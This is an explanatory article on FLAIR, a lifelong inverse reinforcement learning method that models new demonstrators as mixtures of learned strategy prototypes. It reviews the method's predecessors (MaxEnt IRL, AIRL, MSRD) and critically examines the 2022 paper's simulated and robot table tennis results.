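# FLAIR: Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstrations

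## Learning a reward from people with different styles, up to 2020

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics in which people teach a robot a task by performing it, so nobody has to program the movements or write a formula for success. People seldom perform a task the same way. When several people teach a robot arm to return a table tennis ball, one might brush up the back of the ball for topspin while another cuts under it for a slice, and both get it over the net. Software designed to find a single intention behind all the recordings treats both as attempts at the same stroke, and it may infer a stroke that neither person wanted.

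*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) introduced FLAIR, a method that keeps a small set of learned strategies. FLAIR represents each new person as a weighted mixture of those strategies if it can, and otherwise trains a new one. The team was Letian Chen, Sravan Jayanthi, Rohan Paleja, Daniel Martin, Viacheslav Zakharov and Matthew Gombolay, all at Georgia Tech.

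FLAIR builds on a method that Chen, Paleja and Gombolay published in 2020, which in turn builds on two decades of work on inferring what people want from what they do. Gombolay was Chen's doctoral adviser. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Letian Chen* (2025) describes a thesis that begins with reusing learned strategies, then covers safety and teaching robots through language. Paleja has since become an assistant professor at Purdue.

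### Rewards behind behaviour

Researchers usually describe a robot's task as a sequence of states and actions. In table tennis the state includes the position of the ball and the angles of the robot's joints, and an action moves those joints. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function gives a number for each state, or for each action in a state. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

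$$R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. It needs a good reward, which even specialists find hard to write. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward a demonstrator seems to pursue, so that a policy can train on it. This is harder than copying the demonstrator's actions, but a reward can still guide the robot after circumstances change and the copied actions no longer fit.

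Many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. A subtler example is reward shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the true reward at every step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Along an endless trajectory the additions cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on what the robot does. The best policy is therefore unchanged, and we can't tell the two rewards apart by watching an optimal demonstrator, however long we watch.

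Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the choice with an assumption about how people behave. Leaving aside chance events in the environment, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return:

$$P(\tau)\propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. IRL then looks for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. This rules out the all-zero reward, which makes a careful demonstration no more likely than random movement. It also allows for occasional mistakes, which are improbable but not impossible. Shaped versions of a reward still fit the demonstrations equally well, because shaping changes every return from a given starting state by the same amount.

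Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On journeys held back for testing, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The model used one set of preferences for all 25 drivers.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The taxi model relied on a known road map and a hand-made list of road features. A robot arm hitting a ball offers neither. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with neural networks and practice. Their method, AIRL, trains a reward to tell demonstrations from the policy's behaviour while the policy learns to earn that reward. It starts with a set of demonstrations and an untrained policy $\pi$, and repeats four steps:

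1. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train a classifier, the discriminator $D$, to estimate the probability that a given step came from a demonstration and not from the policy.
3. Compute a reward for each step from the discriminator: $\log D-\log(1-D)$.
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The discriminator has a prescribed form:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

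The robot's policy gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, so only $f$ has to be learned. Putting this $D$ into step 3 gives $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is the learned reward plus a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes. The bonus keeps the policy varied, as the maximum-entropy assumption requires. Once the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and the policy needs no further correction.

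Splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$ is meant to separate shaping from the demonstrator's goal. The terms in $h$ have the same form as the additions in $\Phi$, so they can absorb the shaping and leave $g$, which depends only on the current state, to represent the goal. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected and the true reward depends only on the state.

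They also tested AIRL on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. They disabled and shrank two of its legs, then trained a new policy on the reward AIRL had recovered from the intact ant. The new policy turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs, scoring 130. A policy copied from the intact ant did not move forward and scored −59. The recovered reward therefore carried over to a different body, though it worked much less well than the true reward, which produced a score of 316.

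All of this supposes that the demonstrations come from one optimal policy. A pile of topspins and slices does not.

### One model for everyone, or one for each person

The easiest approach is to ignore differences in style and train one model on all the demonstrations. This uses all the data, but a single reward has to fit habits that contradict each other, and the individual styles are lost. In earlier research on airline pilots flying a prescribed flight plan, the pilots differed so much that learning from a single flight and discarding the rest was more practical.

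Training a separate model for each person keeps the styles apart. In *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, a workshop paper that preceded FLAIR, Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022) object that a person will not give many demonstrations, and that a few are not enough to determine the person's intention. Separate models also prevent the robot from using what it learned from nine people when a tenth teaches it the same stroke.

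Some researchers compromise by clustering similar demonstrations and running IRL on each group. Others alternate between assigning demonstrations to groups, in proportion to how well each group's reward explains them, and refitting the rewards. Some versions also infer the number of groups. All of these methods fit each reward to only part of the data, which makes the ambiguity worse. For example, a topspin group and a slice group both contain evidence that the ball should land on the far side of the table, but these methods cannot pool it.

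### Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, found a way to pool it. Their method, Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), gives style $i$ the reward

$$R_i=R_{\text{Task}}+\alpha_i R_{\text{S-}i}$$

The task reward $R_{\text{Task}}$ is common to all demonstrators. The strategy reward $R_{\text{S-}i}$ belongs to one style, and its weight $\alpha_i$ is fixed before training. Each reward is a separate neural network, and each style has its own policy. The idea is that people put completing the task ahead of how they do it, so whatever their demonstrations share is a good guide to the task. The method is meant for demonstrators who differ in style but are all competent. *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Chen, 2020), a thesis from the same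 year, treats differences in skill as a separate problem with separate algorithms.

The sum alone does not settle what belongs in which part. One could move any amount out of the task reward and into every strategy reward, suitably scaled, and each $R_i$ would come out the same. MSRD therefore adds a penalty to AIRL's training objective. For each style it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[\log D_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\log(1-D_i)]-\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert R_{\text{S-}i}\rVert_2\big]$$

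where $D_i$ is AIRL's discriminator with $R_i$ in the place of $f$. (MSRD leaves out the shaping terms in $h$.) The first two terms are AIRL's usual objective. The last one charges for the size of the strategy reward's output. Anything useful to every style costs nothing in the task reward and incurs a charge in each strategy reward, so common knowledge tends to collect in the task reward, and the strategy rewards keep what is peculiar to their style.

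Chen and colleagues first considered giving each style a complete reward network and penalizing its distance from a shared one. They rejected this as inefficient because the shared network would constrain the others before it had learned anything useful. In the version they adopted, the discriminator's error trains the task reward directly.

In each round of training, MSRD takes the styles one at a time. It runs the style's policy to generate trajectories and draws an equal number of that style's demonstrations. It then updates the two reward networks to distinguish the trajectories from the demonstrations, and improves the policy on the combined reward.

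### The 2020 experiments

Two of the three tests took place in simulation, where the true reward is available for comparison. One task was to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, with 20 styles such as leaning a little to the left or to the right. The other was to move a one-legged "hopper" forwards, with two styles, hopping and crawling. Chen and colleagues produced the demonstrations without human participants, by training policies on the task's true reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another.

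They then scored a separate set of good and bad trajectories with both the learned task reward and the true one. The table gives the correlations.

| Task | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |

The pendulum result is what one would expect if a single reward works poorly with many styles. AIRL's reward had overfitted to some of the 20 styles and included their habits as part of the task, so it was inaccurate for the others. The hopper had only two styles, so there was less variation to distort the reward, and the gap is small.

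The baseline for the strategy rewards was AIRL trained on each style separately. On the pendulum, the correlation with the true preference averaged 0.779 for MSRD and 0.635 for AIRL. This difference is statistically significant at the 5% level in the one-tailed test used (p = 0.043), but would not be in a two-tailed test. On the hopper, MSRD reached 0.85 for hopping and 0.93 for crawling, compared with 0.80 and 0.82 for AIRL. In a more direct check of whether each strategy reward favoured its own style, 16 of the 20 pendulum rewards gave their highest score to the matching trajectory.

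One reason to discount the simulated results somewhat is that the artificial demonstrators maximised a task reward plus a weighted style bonus, which is exactly the structure MSRD assumes. The simulations cannot show whether people's preferences split so neatly.

In the third test, ten graduate students taught a real robot arm three table tennis strokes (push, slice and topspin) by moving the arm through them, on both the forehand and the backhand. Each student watched a video of the stroke, practised, and then recorded three successful returns for every combination. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls fed to it, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. When Chen and colleagues altered the recordings so that the ball appeared to miss, the average task reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, so the learned reward reflected whether the ball was returned.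 The test shows that MSRD works on human data, but not that it works better than AIRL, which they did not run on the robot.

### Labels and late arrivals

The students played the strokes they were told to play, so every recording was labeled with its style. MSRD needs that label for every demonstration because it determines which strategy reward and which policy the demonstration trains. Someone teaching a robot at home will not supply a label, and paying a third party to label the recordings costs money and introduces mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a method could infer the missing labels, but left this to future work.

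MSRD also needs all the data at once. It trains on a fixed list of styles, which cannot include a person who arrives after training has finished, and it has no way to build that person's policy from the policies it already has. FLAIR set out to remove the need for both labels and a complete data set.

*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) applied IRL to data that arrives over time, but for a robot learning a series of different tasks, such as loading the dishwasher and later setting the table. Its algorithm builds each task's reward as a weighted combination of shared components and refines those components with every new task, which can also improve the rewards for earlier tasks. FLAIR instead learns from a series of people who all do the same task.

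The line between different tasks and different styles of one task is not sharp. In one test, Mendez and colleagues simulated 100 drivers on the same highway, each with a preferred lane and speed, and treated every driver as a separate task. Formally, that comes close to 100 styles of a single task. But the algorithm received 256 demonstrations from each driver, and it had no separate part of the reward for what all drivers want. After it learned a new driver's reward, a policy still had to be computed. Mendez and colleagues cite a closer precedent, a 2013 method by Tanwani and Billard that starts from previously learned rewards when a new expert demonstrates the same task. In FLAIR's problem, the demonstrations come one at a time and without labels, and the robot has to match each of them with as little practice as possible.

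## How FLAIR works

Jayanthi and colleagues presented the first version of FLAIR at a workshop in February 2022 as Dynamic Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (DMSRD). It already had the main parts: the search for a mixture, AIRL as the fallback, and MSRD's split between a task reward and strategy rewards. It also added a training signal, Between-Class Discrimination (BCD), which trains each strategy reward to score a demonstration by how much of that strategy it contains.

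FLAIR, which Chen and colleagues released in September, keeps most of this design but changes how the policies combine. It applies BCD after every demonstration, whereas DMSRD did so only after modelling a demonstration as a mixture. It starts updating rewards once there are three strategies instead of two. The workshop paper had left open whether a more sophisticated search would find better mixtures, and the FLAIR paper compares four search methods.

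### From a demonstration to a policy

FLAIR stores each learned strategy as a prototype, which has its own policy and its own strategy reward. A new demonstration sets off the following steps:

1. Search for the mixture of prototypes whose behaviour comes closest to the demonstration. The yardstick is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
2. If the divergence is below a threshold $\epsilon$, store the mixture's weights and skip to step 5.
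3. Otherwise, train a new policy on the demonstration with AIRL and measure its divergence too.
4. Keep whichever fits better. If the new policy wins, it becomes a prototype, and the demonstration becomes that prototype's "pure" demonstration.
5. Update the rewards and the prototypes' policies.

The first demonstration always becomes a prototype because there are no earlier prototypes to mix. For the second, the only available mixture is the first prototype by itself.

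A policy mixture averages actions. In state $s$, FLAIR draws an action $a_j$ from each of the $M$ prototypes' policies, and the robot carries out

$$a=\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,a_j,\qquad a_j\sim\pi_j(\cdot\mid s),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j=1$$

DMSRD instead averaged the prototypes' mean actions and added random variation to the result. In both versions, the weights stay fixed throughout the trajectory. This blending differs from choosing one prototype at random with probability $w_j$. With weights of 0.7 for topspin and 0.3 for slice, FLAIR plays a single blended stroke every time, while random choice would produce a topspin on 70% of balls and a slice on the rest.

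FLAIR tries a mixture first because searching for one takes fewer runs of the task than training a new policy. In the Inverted Pendulum simulation, training a new policy takes 600 iterations of ten episodes each, or 6,000 complete runs. The search for a mixture takes at most 2,000 runs and can stop much sooner. If no mixture fits a demonstration, FLAIR uses more runs than training alone would, because it has to train a new policy after the failed search.

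### Measuring the fit

FLAIR compares the states in the demonstration with the states that a policy visits. If $p$ is the distribution of the demonstration's states and $q$ that of the policy's, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,ds$$

The measure averages over the demonstration's states, so it penalizes a policy heavily for missing states the demonstrator visited and less for also visiting others. It also ignores the order of the states, so two trajectories through the same states in a different sequence would count as identical, although states that include velocities preserve some information about direction.

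Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ themselves, only samples from them, so FLAIR estimates the divergence from distances between neighbouring states. For each state in the demonstration, let $\rho_i$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the demonstration's other states, and $\nu_i$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the policy's states. If the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the two distances are similar. If the policy rarely comes near that state, $\nu_i$ is much larger. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, give the standard formula, which for large samples is approximately

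$$\hat D=\frac{d}{N_{\text{demo}}}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i}+\log\frac{N_{\text{policy}}}{N_{\text{demo}}-1}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state and the two $N$s count the states in each sample.

KL divergence is never negative, but this estimate of it can be. In one Inverted Pendulum trial, the best mixtures FLAIR found for three of eight demonstrations had negative estimates, the lowest being −2.85. The estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, but *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) notes that it is biased in finite samples and that the bias typically grows with dimension. The theory behind the estimate also assumes independent samples, but each state in a trajectory is close to the one before it.

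FLAIR's threshold is therefore specific to each task. Chen and colleagues set it to 1.0 for Inverted Pendulum, 40 for Lunar Lander (steering a spacecraft to a landing pad) and 8 for Bipedal Walker (making a two-legged robot walk). They chose the pendulum value by watching videos of mixtures and judging how well the mixtures matched the demonstrations. A lower threshold gives closer fits but sends more demonstrations to AIRL, so someone using FLAIR on a new task would have to find a suitable value for it.

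### Searching for the weights

FLAIR cannot follow a gradient to find the weights, because the simulator provides no way to calculate how a small change in them would change the states the robot visits. Instead, FLAIR draws weights at random, runs the resulting policies and keeps the one with the lowest estimated divergence. Random search is reasonable here because the prototypes' neural networks stay fixed, which leaves only one number to find with two prototypes and five with six.

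FLAIR does the runs in parallel, thirty at a time for Inverted Pendulum and nine at a time for the other tasks. The search ends after any batch in which a mixture meets the threshold, so it may miss a better one. It is capped at 2,000 samples for Inverted Pendulum and 900 for Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. With so many noisy estimates, the lowest is usually low partly by chance. For Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, FLAIR reduces this problem by running every set of weights three times and pooling the states.

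Chen and colleagues compared random search with three standard alternatives on eight demonstrations in a single Inverted Pendulum trial:

| Search method | How it chooses weights to try | Average estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | Moves a group of candidates towards the best ones so far | 2.76 |
| Random search | Draws them at random | 2.78 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Uses a statistical model of earlier results | 5.13 |
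| CMA-ES | Samples from a distribution that it reshapes after each round | 18.69 |

The paper concludes that random search outperformed the other methods, but it tied with particle swarm, which had the lower average and the better fit on five of the eight demonstrations. On the eighth demonstration, particle swarm reached −1.35 and random search only 2.52. With a threshold of 1.0, FLAIR would accept particle swarm's mixture at once but would start training a new policy after random search's. A weak search can thus add a prototype that FLAIR does not need. On the sixth demonstration, no method got below 18.8, which suggests that no mixture of the existing prototypes could fit it well.

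### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose FLAIR has learned topspin from one user and slice from another, and the divergence threshold is 1.0. A third user demonstrates a flat stroke. Weights of 0.7 on topspin and 0.3 on slice give an estimated divergence of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so FLAIR stores those weights and doesn't train a new policy.

On the robot arm, an action is a small change in the position of each of seven joints. Suppose that at some moment the topspin policy's output would turn the wrist by +2.0 degrees and the slice policy's by −3.0 degrees. The third user's robot turns it by

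$$0.7\times 2.0+0.3\times(-3.0)=0.5\ \text{degrees}$$

and averages the other six joints with the same weights. Two more users then arrive, and each takes a different route through the algorithm.

| User | Best mixture's divergence | New policy's divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, flat stroke | 0.6 | No training needed | Keep the mixture |
| Fourth, lob | 5.2 | 0.8 | Add a lob prototype |
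| Fifth, uneven slice | 1.9 | 2.6 | Keep the mixture |

The fourth user's weights are 0, 0 and 1, because the new prototype represents that user completely. The fifth user shows why step 4 is needed, since AIRL has only one demonstration to learn from and may do worse than a mediocre mixture. In that case, FLAIR keeps the mixture even though it failed the threshold. The threshold therefore determines only when FLAIR looks for a better option and does not guarantee a minimum quality.

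### Between-Class Discrimination

Once it has three prototypes, FLAIR updates its rewards and policies after every demonstration. Jayanthi and colleagues delayed these updates in DMSRD to avoid biasing the task reward, since you cannot tell from one person's demonstration which habits other people share. The updates include 400 iterations of MSRD training for Inverted Pendulum and 100 for each of the other tasks.

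MSRD trains each strategy reward only on that strategy's pure demonstrations. The topspin reward is never trained on a slice, so it might give one a high score. BCD addresses this problem, and it is the only part of the update in which demonstrations like the third user's affect the rewards.

Let $\eta_j(\tau)$ be the return of trajectory $\tau$ under strategy reward $j$ alone, and $\tau_j^{\text{pure}}$ the pure demonstration of prototype $j$. If $w_{i,j}$ is the weight of demonstration $i$ on prototype $j$, the BCD loss for that strategy reward is

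$$L_{\text{BCD}}(j)=\sum_i\Big(e^{\eta_j(\tau_i)}-w_{i,j}\,e^{\eta_j(\tau_j^{\text{pure}})}\Big)^2$$

A term is zero when $\eta_j(\tau_i)=\eta_j(\tau_j^{\text{pure}})+\log w_{i,j}$. In the example, the logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3 are −0.36 and −1.20, so the third user's stroke should have a return 0.36 below that of the pure topspin under the topspin reward, and 1.20 below that of the pure slice under the slice reward. When a demonstration does not use a strategy, the second part of the term is zero, and training pushes the demonstration's return under that strategy's reward as low as it can.

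The squared error depends on the level of the returns as well as the gap between them, which is a weakness. If the topspin reward gave both the pure topspin and the third user's stroke a return of 0, the error would be $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$. If it gave both −5, the gap would be equally wrong, but the error would be only about 0.000004. BCD therefore has little effect on a strategy reward whose returns are all strongly negative, unless the rest of the training raises them.

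Chen and colleagues justify the loss with a result they call Lemma 1:

$$w_{i,j}=\frac{P(\tau_i;\text{S-}j)}{P(\tau_j^{\text{pure}};\text{S-}j)}=\frac{e^{\eta_j(\tau_i)}}{e^{\eta_j(\tau_j^{\text{pure}})}}$$

Here $P(\tau;\text{S-}j)$ is the probability of a trajectory from someone who pursues strategy reward $j$ under the maximum-entropy assumption. It equals $e^{\eta_j(\tau)}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing one such probability by another cancels $Z$, which gives the second equality. This is the proof's only derivation. The paper calls the first equality, that a mixture weight equals a ratio of probabilities, "our assumption".

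The full maximum-entropy probability, as given in *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), has an additional factor for how likely the environment was to start and respond as it did. This factor cancels only if it is the same for both trajectories, as it would be in a deterministic simulator with a fixed starting state. It may not cancel when the ball arrives differently each time.

The assumption is hard to defend as a literal claim. A weight of 0.7 is topspin's share of an averaged joint command, which doesn't imply that a topspin player would produce the blended stroke 70% as often as a pure topspin stroke. For a weight of 0.3, the lemma requires a gap of 1.20 however similar the two prototypes are. But if they were almost the same stroke, any blend would be about as likely as either original, and if they were very different, a player of either style might almost never produce the blend.

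BCD seems better treated as a heuristic. It assumes, plausibly, that demonstrations with a larger share of a strategy should score higher on that strategy's reward, and the exponential formula is one convenient way to enforce this. Chen and colleagues tested FLAIR with and without BCD to see whether it helps.

### Where averaging fails

The average of two good actions can be a bad one. If one prototype drives around the left of an obstacle and another around the right, an equal mixture of the two drives straight into it. A blend can also take the robot into states that neither prototype was trained on, where their outputs may be poor. Strokes that differ more gradually are better suited to blending. On the real robot, a mixture of topspin and slice produced a flat, push-like contact with the ball.

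A mixture also cannot produce actions outside the range of its prototypes' actions. If the topspin and slice policies turn the wrist by +2.0 and −3.0 degrees in some state, no weights will turn it by +4.0. All the joints share the same weights, so a mixture cannot reproduce a user whose wrist moves as in a topspin and whose elbow moves as in a slice, even if each joint stays within its range. The weights are also fixed for the whole stroke, so a mixture cannot reproduce someone who starts the stroke one way and finishes it the other.

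FLAIR tests each mixture by running it and estimating how far its behaviour diverges from the demonstration. A robot that drives into the obstacle misses the states the demonstrator passed through to go around it, so its estimated divergence should be high. The search then rejects that mixture in favour of one with nearly all its weight on the left or the right policy. If no mixture works, AIRL can learn a new policy with actions outside the range of the existing ones.

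This safeguard is sensible but has limits. The KL check measures how closely a policy's behavior resembles the demonstration, not whether it succeeds at the task, so a stroke can look very similar and still miss the ball. If AIRL also fails, FLAIR keeps the better of two bad policies. The check also requires trying out bad mixtures, which is harmless in a simulator but riskier with a real robot arm.

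### Why the order of arrival matters

The number of prototypes FLAIR creates can depend on the order in which people's demonstrations arrive. In the example, topspin and slice came first and the flat stroke fitted between them, so two prototypes were enough. If the flat stroke had come first, followed by topspin and then slice, FLAIR would have needed three. The flat stroke would become a prototype because it is first, and topspin would become another because the flat stroke alone cannot imitate it. Slice turns the wrist by −3.0 degrees, outside the range of 0.5 to 2.0 that the other two cover, so it would become the third. The flat-stroke prototype would then be redundant, but FLAIR has no step for removing it.

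FLAIR can also make the opposite mistake, because a person modelled with a mediocre mixture keeps it even if a later prototype would fit much better. Another problem, which Jayanthi and colleagues had already noted for DMSRD, arises when early users are similar. If the first few players all happen to aim for the same corner, the task reward may include that habit as part of the task. Their test with 100 demonstrations avoided these problems by presenting the five base policies first and the 95 mixtures of them afterwards, which is the most favourable order.

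Chen and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to pre-train FLAIR on varied demonstrations before it reaches users. This should work if the developers can predict how people will differ, though it gives up some of the benefit of learning from each new user. The other is to use new prototypes to model earlier demonstrations as well, which they describe as "smoothing" instead of "filtering". FLAIR already keeps the old demonstrations for BCD, so this needs no extra storage for them, but every new prototype could trigger a new search for every earlier user. They also hope to find the smallest set of strategies that could explain all the demonstrations.

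Neither remedy deals with forgetting. FLAIR stores each user's weights once but keeps training the policies they combine, so an early user's robot can change without any new demonstration from that user. AIRL makes this worse because, as Ni and colleagues explain, its reward and policy change together in small steps, and the reward can't be used later to retrain the policy. Their method, f-IRL, learns a stationary reward that can. Chen and colleagues name f-IRL as a possible replacement for AIRL in FLAIR but call it "notoriously slow", because it must alternate between training the reward and training the policy.

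## What the 2022 experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested the whole FLAIR algorithm in three simulators, using artificial demonstrations. They also ran a study with real people and a robot arm that plays table tennis, which tested only one part of the algorithm, the choice of a mixture.

### Three simulated tasks

The simulated tasks were Inverted Pendulum, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. For each task, Chen and colleagues produced ten demonstrations with DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which rewards a set of policies for being easy to tell apart. They added the task's reward so that the policies would also learn the task. The pendulum carts slid or swung along the rail, the landers took different flight paths, and the walkers limped, ran or hopped.

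FLAIR received the ten demonstrations one at a time, without labels. The baselines were AIRL, which trained a separate policy on each demonstration, and MSRD, which trained on all ten at once with the true style labels. All three methods used the same number of episodes (complete runs of the task), and each had three trials. FLAIR created an average of 6.3 prototypes for the pendulum, 5.3 for the lander and 3.3 for the walker, and modelled the other demonstrations as mixtures of these prototypes.

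The table gives each method's environment return, which is the total reward under the simulator's true reward function, and the estimated KL divergence between its policies and the demonstrations. A higher return and a lower divergence are better.

| Task | Measure | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | Return | −172.7 | −166.4 | −38.5 |
| Inverted Pendulum | KL divergence | 4.08 | 7.67 | 4.01 |
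| Lunar Lander | Return | −7,418.1 | −9,895.3 | −6,346.6 |
| Lunar Lander | KL divergence | 72.0 | 70.9 | 67.2 |
| Bipedal Walker | Return | −30,637.2 | −74,166.0 | −7,064.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | KL divergence | 13.0 | 32.6 | 12.1 |

The returns are so negative because Chen and colleagues changed the simulators. Normally an episode ends when the policy fails, for example when the walker falls over. They instead gave every episode a fixed length of 1,000 steps, or 500 for the lander, so a policy that fails early can keep collecting penalties until the end. MSRD's walkers lost an average of 74 points per step.

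FLAIR's returns are the best in all three tasks, but they are poor on the lander. FLAIR did well on the pendulum, where the reward is minus the pole's angle. If the simulator measures angles in radians, FLAIR's pole leaned by about 2 degrees on average and the baselines' by about 10. The lander loses 0.3 points for each step it fires its engine and 100 for crashing. Firing on all 500 steps would lose only 150 points, so FLAIR's average of −6,346.6 must include a lot of crash penalties.

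### How much better FLAIR was

In their published abstract, Chen and colleagues report that FLAIR improved returns by an average of 57%. This is the average of its gains over the better baseline in each task, which they give as 77%, 14% and 80%. However, the walker returns in their table work out to a gain of 77%, not 80%, which lowers the average to 56%.

That slip is minor. The bigger problem is that a percentage gain in a negative score depends on where the reward's zero is set. If the pendulum task awarded one extra point at each of its 1,000 steps, every policy would score 1,000 points more without behaving differently. FLAIR's score would then be 961.5 and MSRD's 833.6, which would make FLAIR 15% better instead of 77%. The 57% is best read as a reduction in penalties under these reward functions.

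In the main paper, stars mark FLAIR's KL divergence results as significant at the 1% level in all three tasks. But these stars match the supplement's overall test, which checks only whether any of the three methods differ. The supplement also compares FLAIR with each baseline separately, and the next table lists the tasks in which FLAIR was significantly better. The table's last row uses DIAYN's own reward for each style, which measures how recognisably a policy performs that style.

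| Measure | Better than AIRL | Better than MSRD |
|---|---|---|
| Environment return | Pendulum | All three |
| KL divergence | Lander | All three |
| True style reward | None | Lander, walker |

Chen and colleagues also describe FLAIR's return on the walker task as significantly better than AIRL's. But the test statistic is 2.32, just below the roughly 2.34 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the supplement's table does not star the result.

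FLAIR therefore clearly beat MSRD, even though MSRD had the labels. It imitated each demonstrator about as well as separate AIRL policies did, and it performed the task better on the pendulum. Matching AIRL is a respectable result, since FLAIR trained new policies for only a third to two-thirds of the demonstrations, but the stars make it look like FLAIR won on every measure, which it did not.

FLAIR did less well on the fourth measure, log likelihood, which is based on how probable a policy makes the demonstrator's recorded actions. FLAIR had the best average on the pendulum, but MSRD had the best on the lander and AIRL on the walker. None of the differences between FLAIR and AIRL was significant, even on the pendulum, where FLAIR averaged −6,525.0 and AIRL −29,216.5. The significance test compares ranks rather than the size of the gaps, so a few very bad AIRL policies probably account for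 much of the difference in averages.

The p-values may also overstate how certain it is that the methods would rank the same way on ten new demonstrations. The tests' degrees of freedom imply 30 comparisons per task, or the same ten demonstrations in each of three trials, so one unusual demonstration counts three times.

Chen and colleagues added a third baseline, InfoGAIL (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017), on the pendulum only. InfoGAIL trains a single policy with an extra input for style and learns the styles from unlabeled data, but it has to be retrained whenever a new demonstration arrives. Its return of −511 and KL divergence of 12.32 were far worse than FLAIR's. They were also worse than those of AIRL and MSRD, so InfoGAIL was a weak baseline here, although it had a better log likelihood than AIRL and MSRD.

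### Whether the learned rewards were accurate

To check how well the learned task reward matched the true one, Chen and colleagues scored 10,000 trajectories of varying quality with both. For this comparison, they trained a single AIRL reward on all ten demonstrations. The table gives the correlations between the learned and true rewards. The pendulum figures for AIRL and MSRD are calculated from the reported test statistics.

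| Task | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | about 0.78 | about 0.92 | 0.953 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.502 | 0.586 | 0.614 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.582 |

The paper reports that FLAIR's correlation was on average 18% higher than the best baseline's. Most of that advantage comes from the walker task, where the correlation was 45% higher. In the other two tasks it was 4% or 5% higher. All the differences are statistically significant, but with 10,000 trajectories even the small gap between 0.614 and 0.586 is enough for significance. The test treats the learned rewards as fixed, so it cannot show whether FLAIR's correlation would still be higher after retraining.

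Chen and colleagues also ran FLAIR on the pendulum without BCD, the training signal that ties each strategy reward to the mixture weights:

| Measure | Without BCD | With BCD |
|---|---|---|
| Environment return | −129.6 | −38.5 |
| KL divergence | 4.44 | 4.01 |
| Task reward correlation | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Distance between predicted and actual weights | 0.43 | 0.03 |

BCD accounts for about 70% of FLAIR's advantage in return over MSRD. Without it, FLAIR's KL divergence would be slightly worse than AIRL's. It is less clear how BCD helps. The task reward was just as accurate without it in these experiments, although Jayanthi and colleagues thought BCD made that reward more accurate by pushing common knowledge into it. The benefit must therefore come through the strategy rewards and the policies trained on them.

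The last row of the table shows how closely the mixture weights predicted from the strategy rewards' scores match the weights from the search, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. BCD trains the rewards to agree with those weights, so the drop to 0.03 confirms that the training worked, but not that the weights describe the demonstrators well. The improvement in return is better evidence that BCD is useful, though it comes from a single task.

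In their tests of DMSRD, Jayanthi and colleagues had used a simpler check of whether each strategy reward could be used to identify the demonstration it belongs to. DMSRD's rewards identified all the demonstrations, while MSRD's identified 57% on the pendulum and 83% on the lander.

### Better landings in the earlier version

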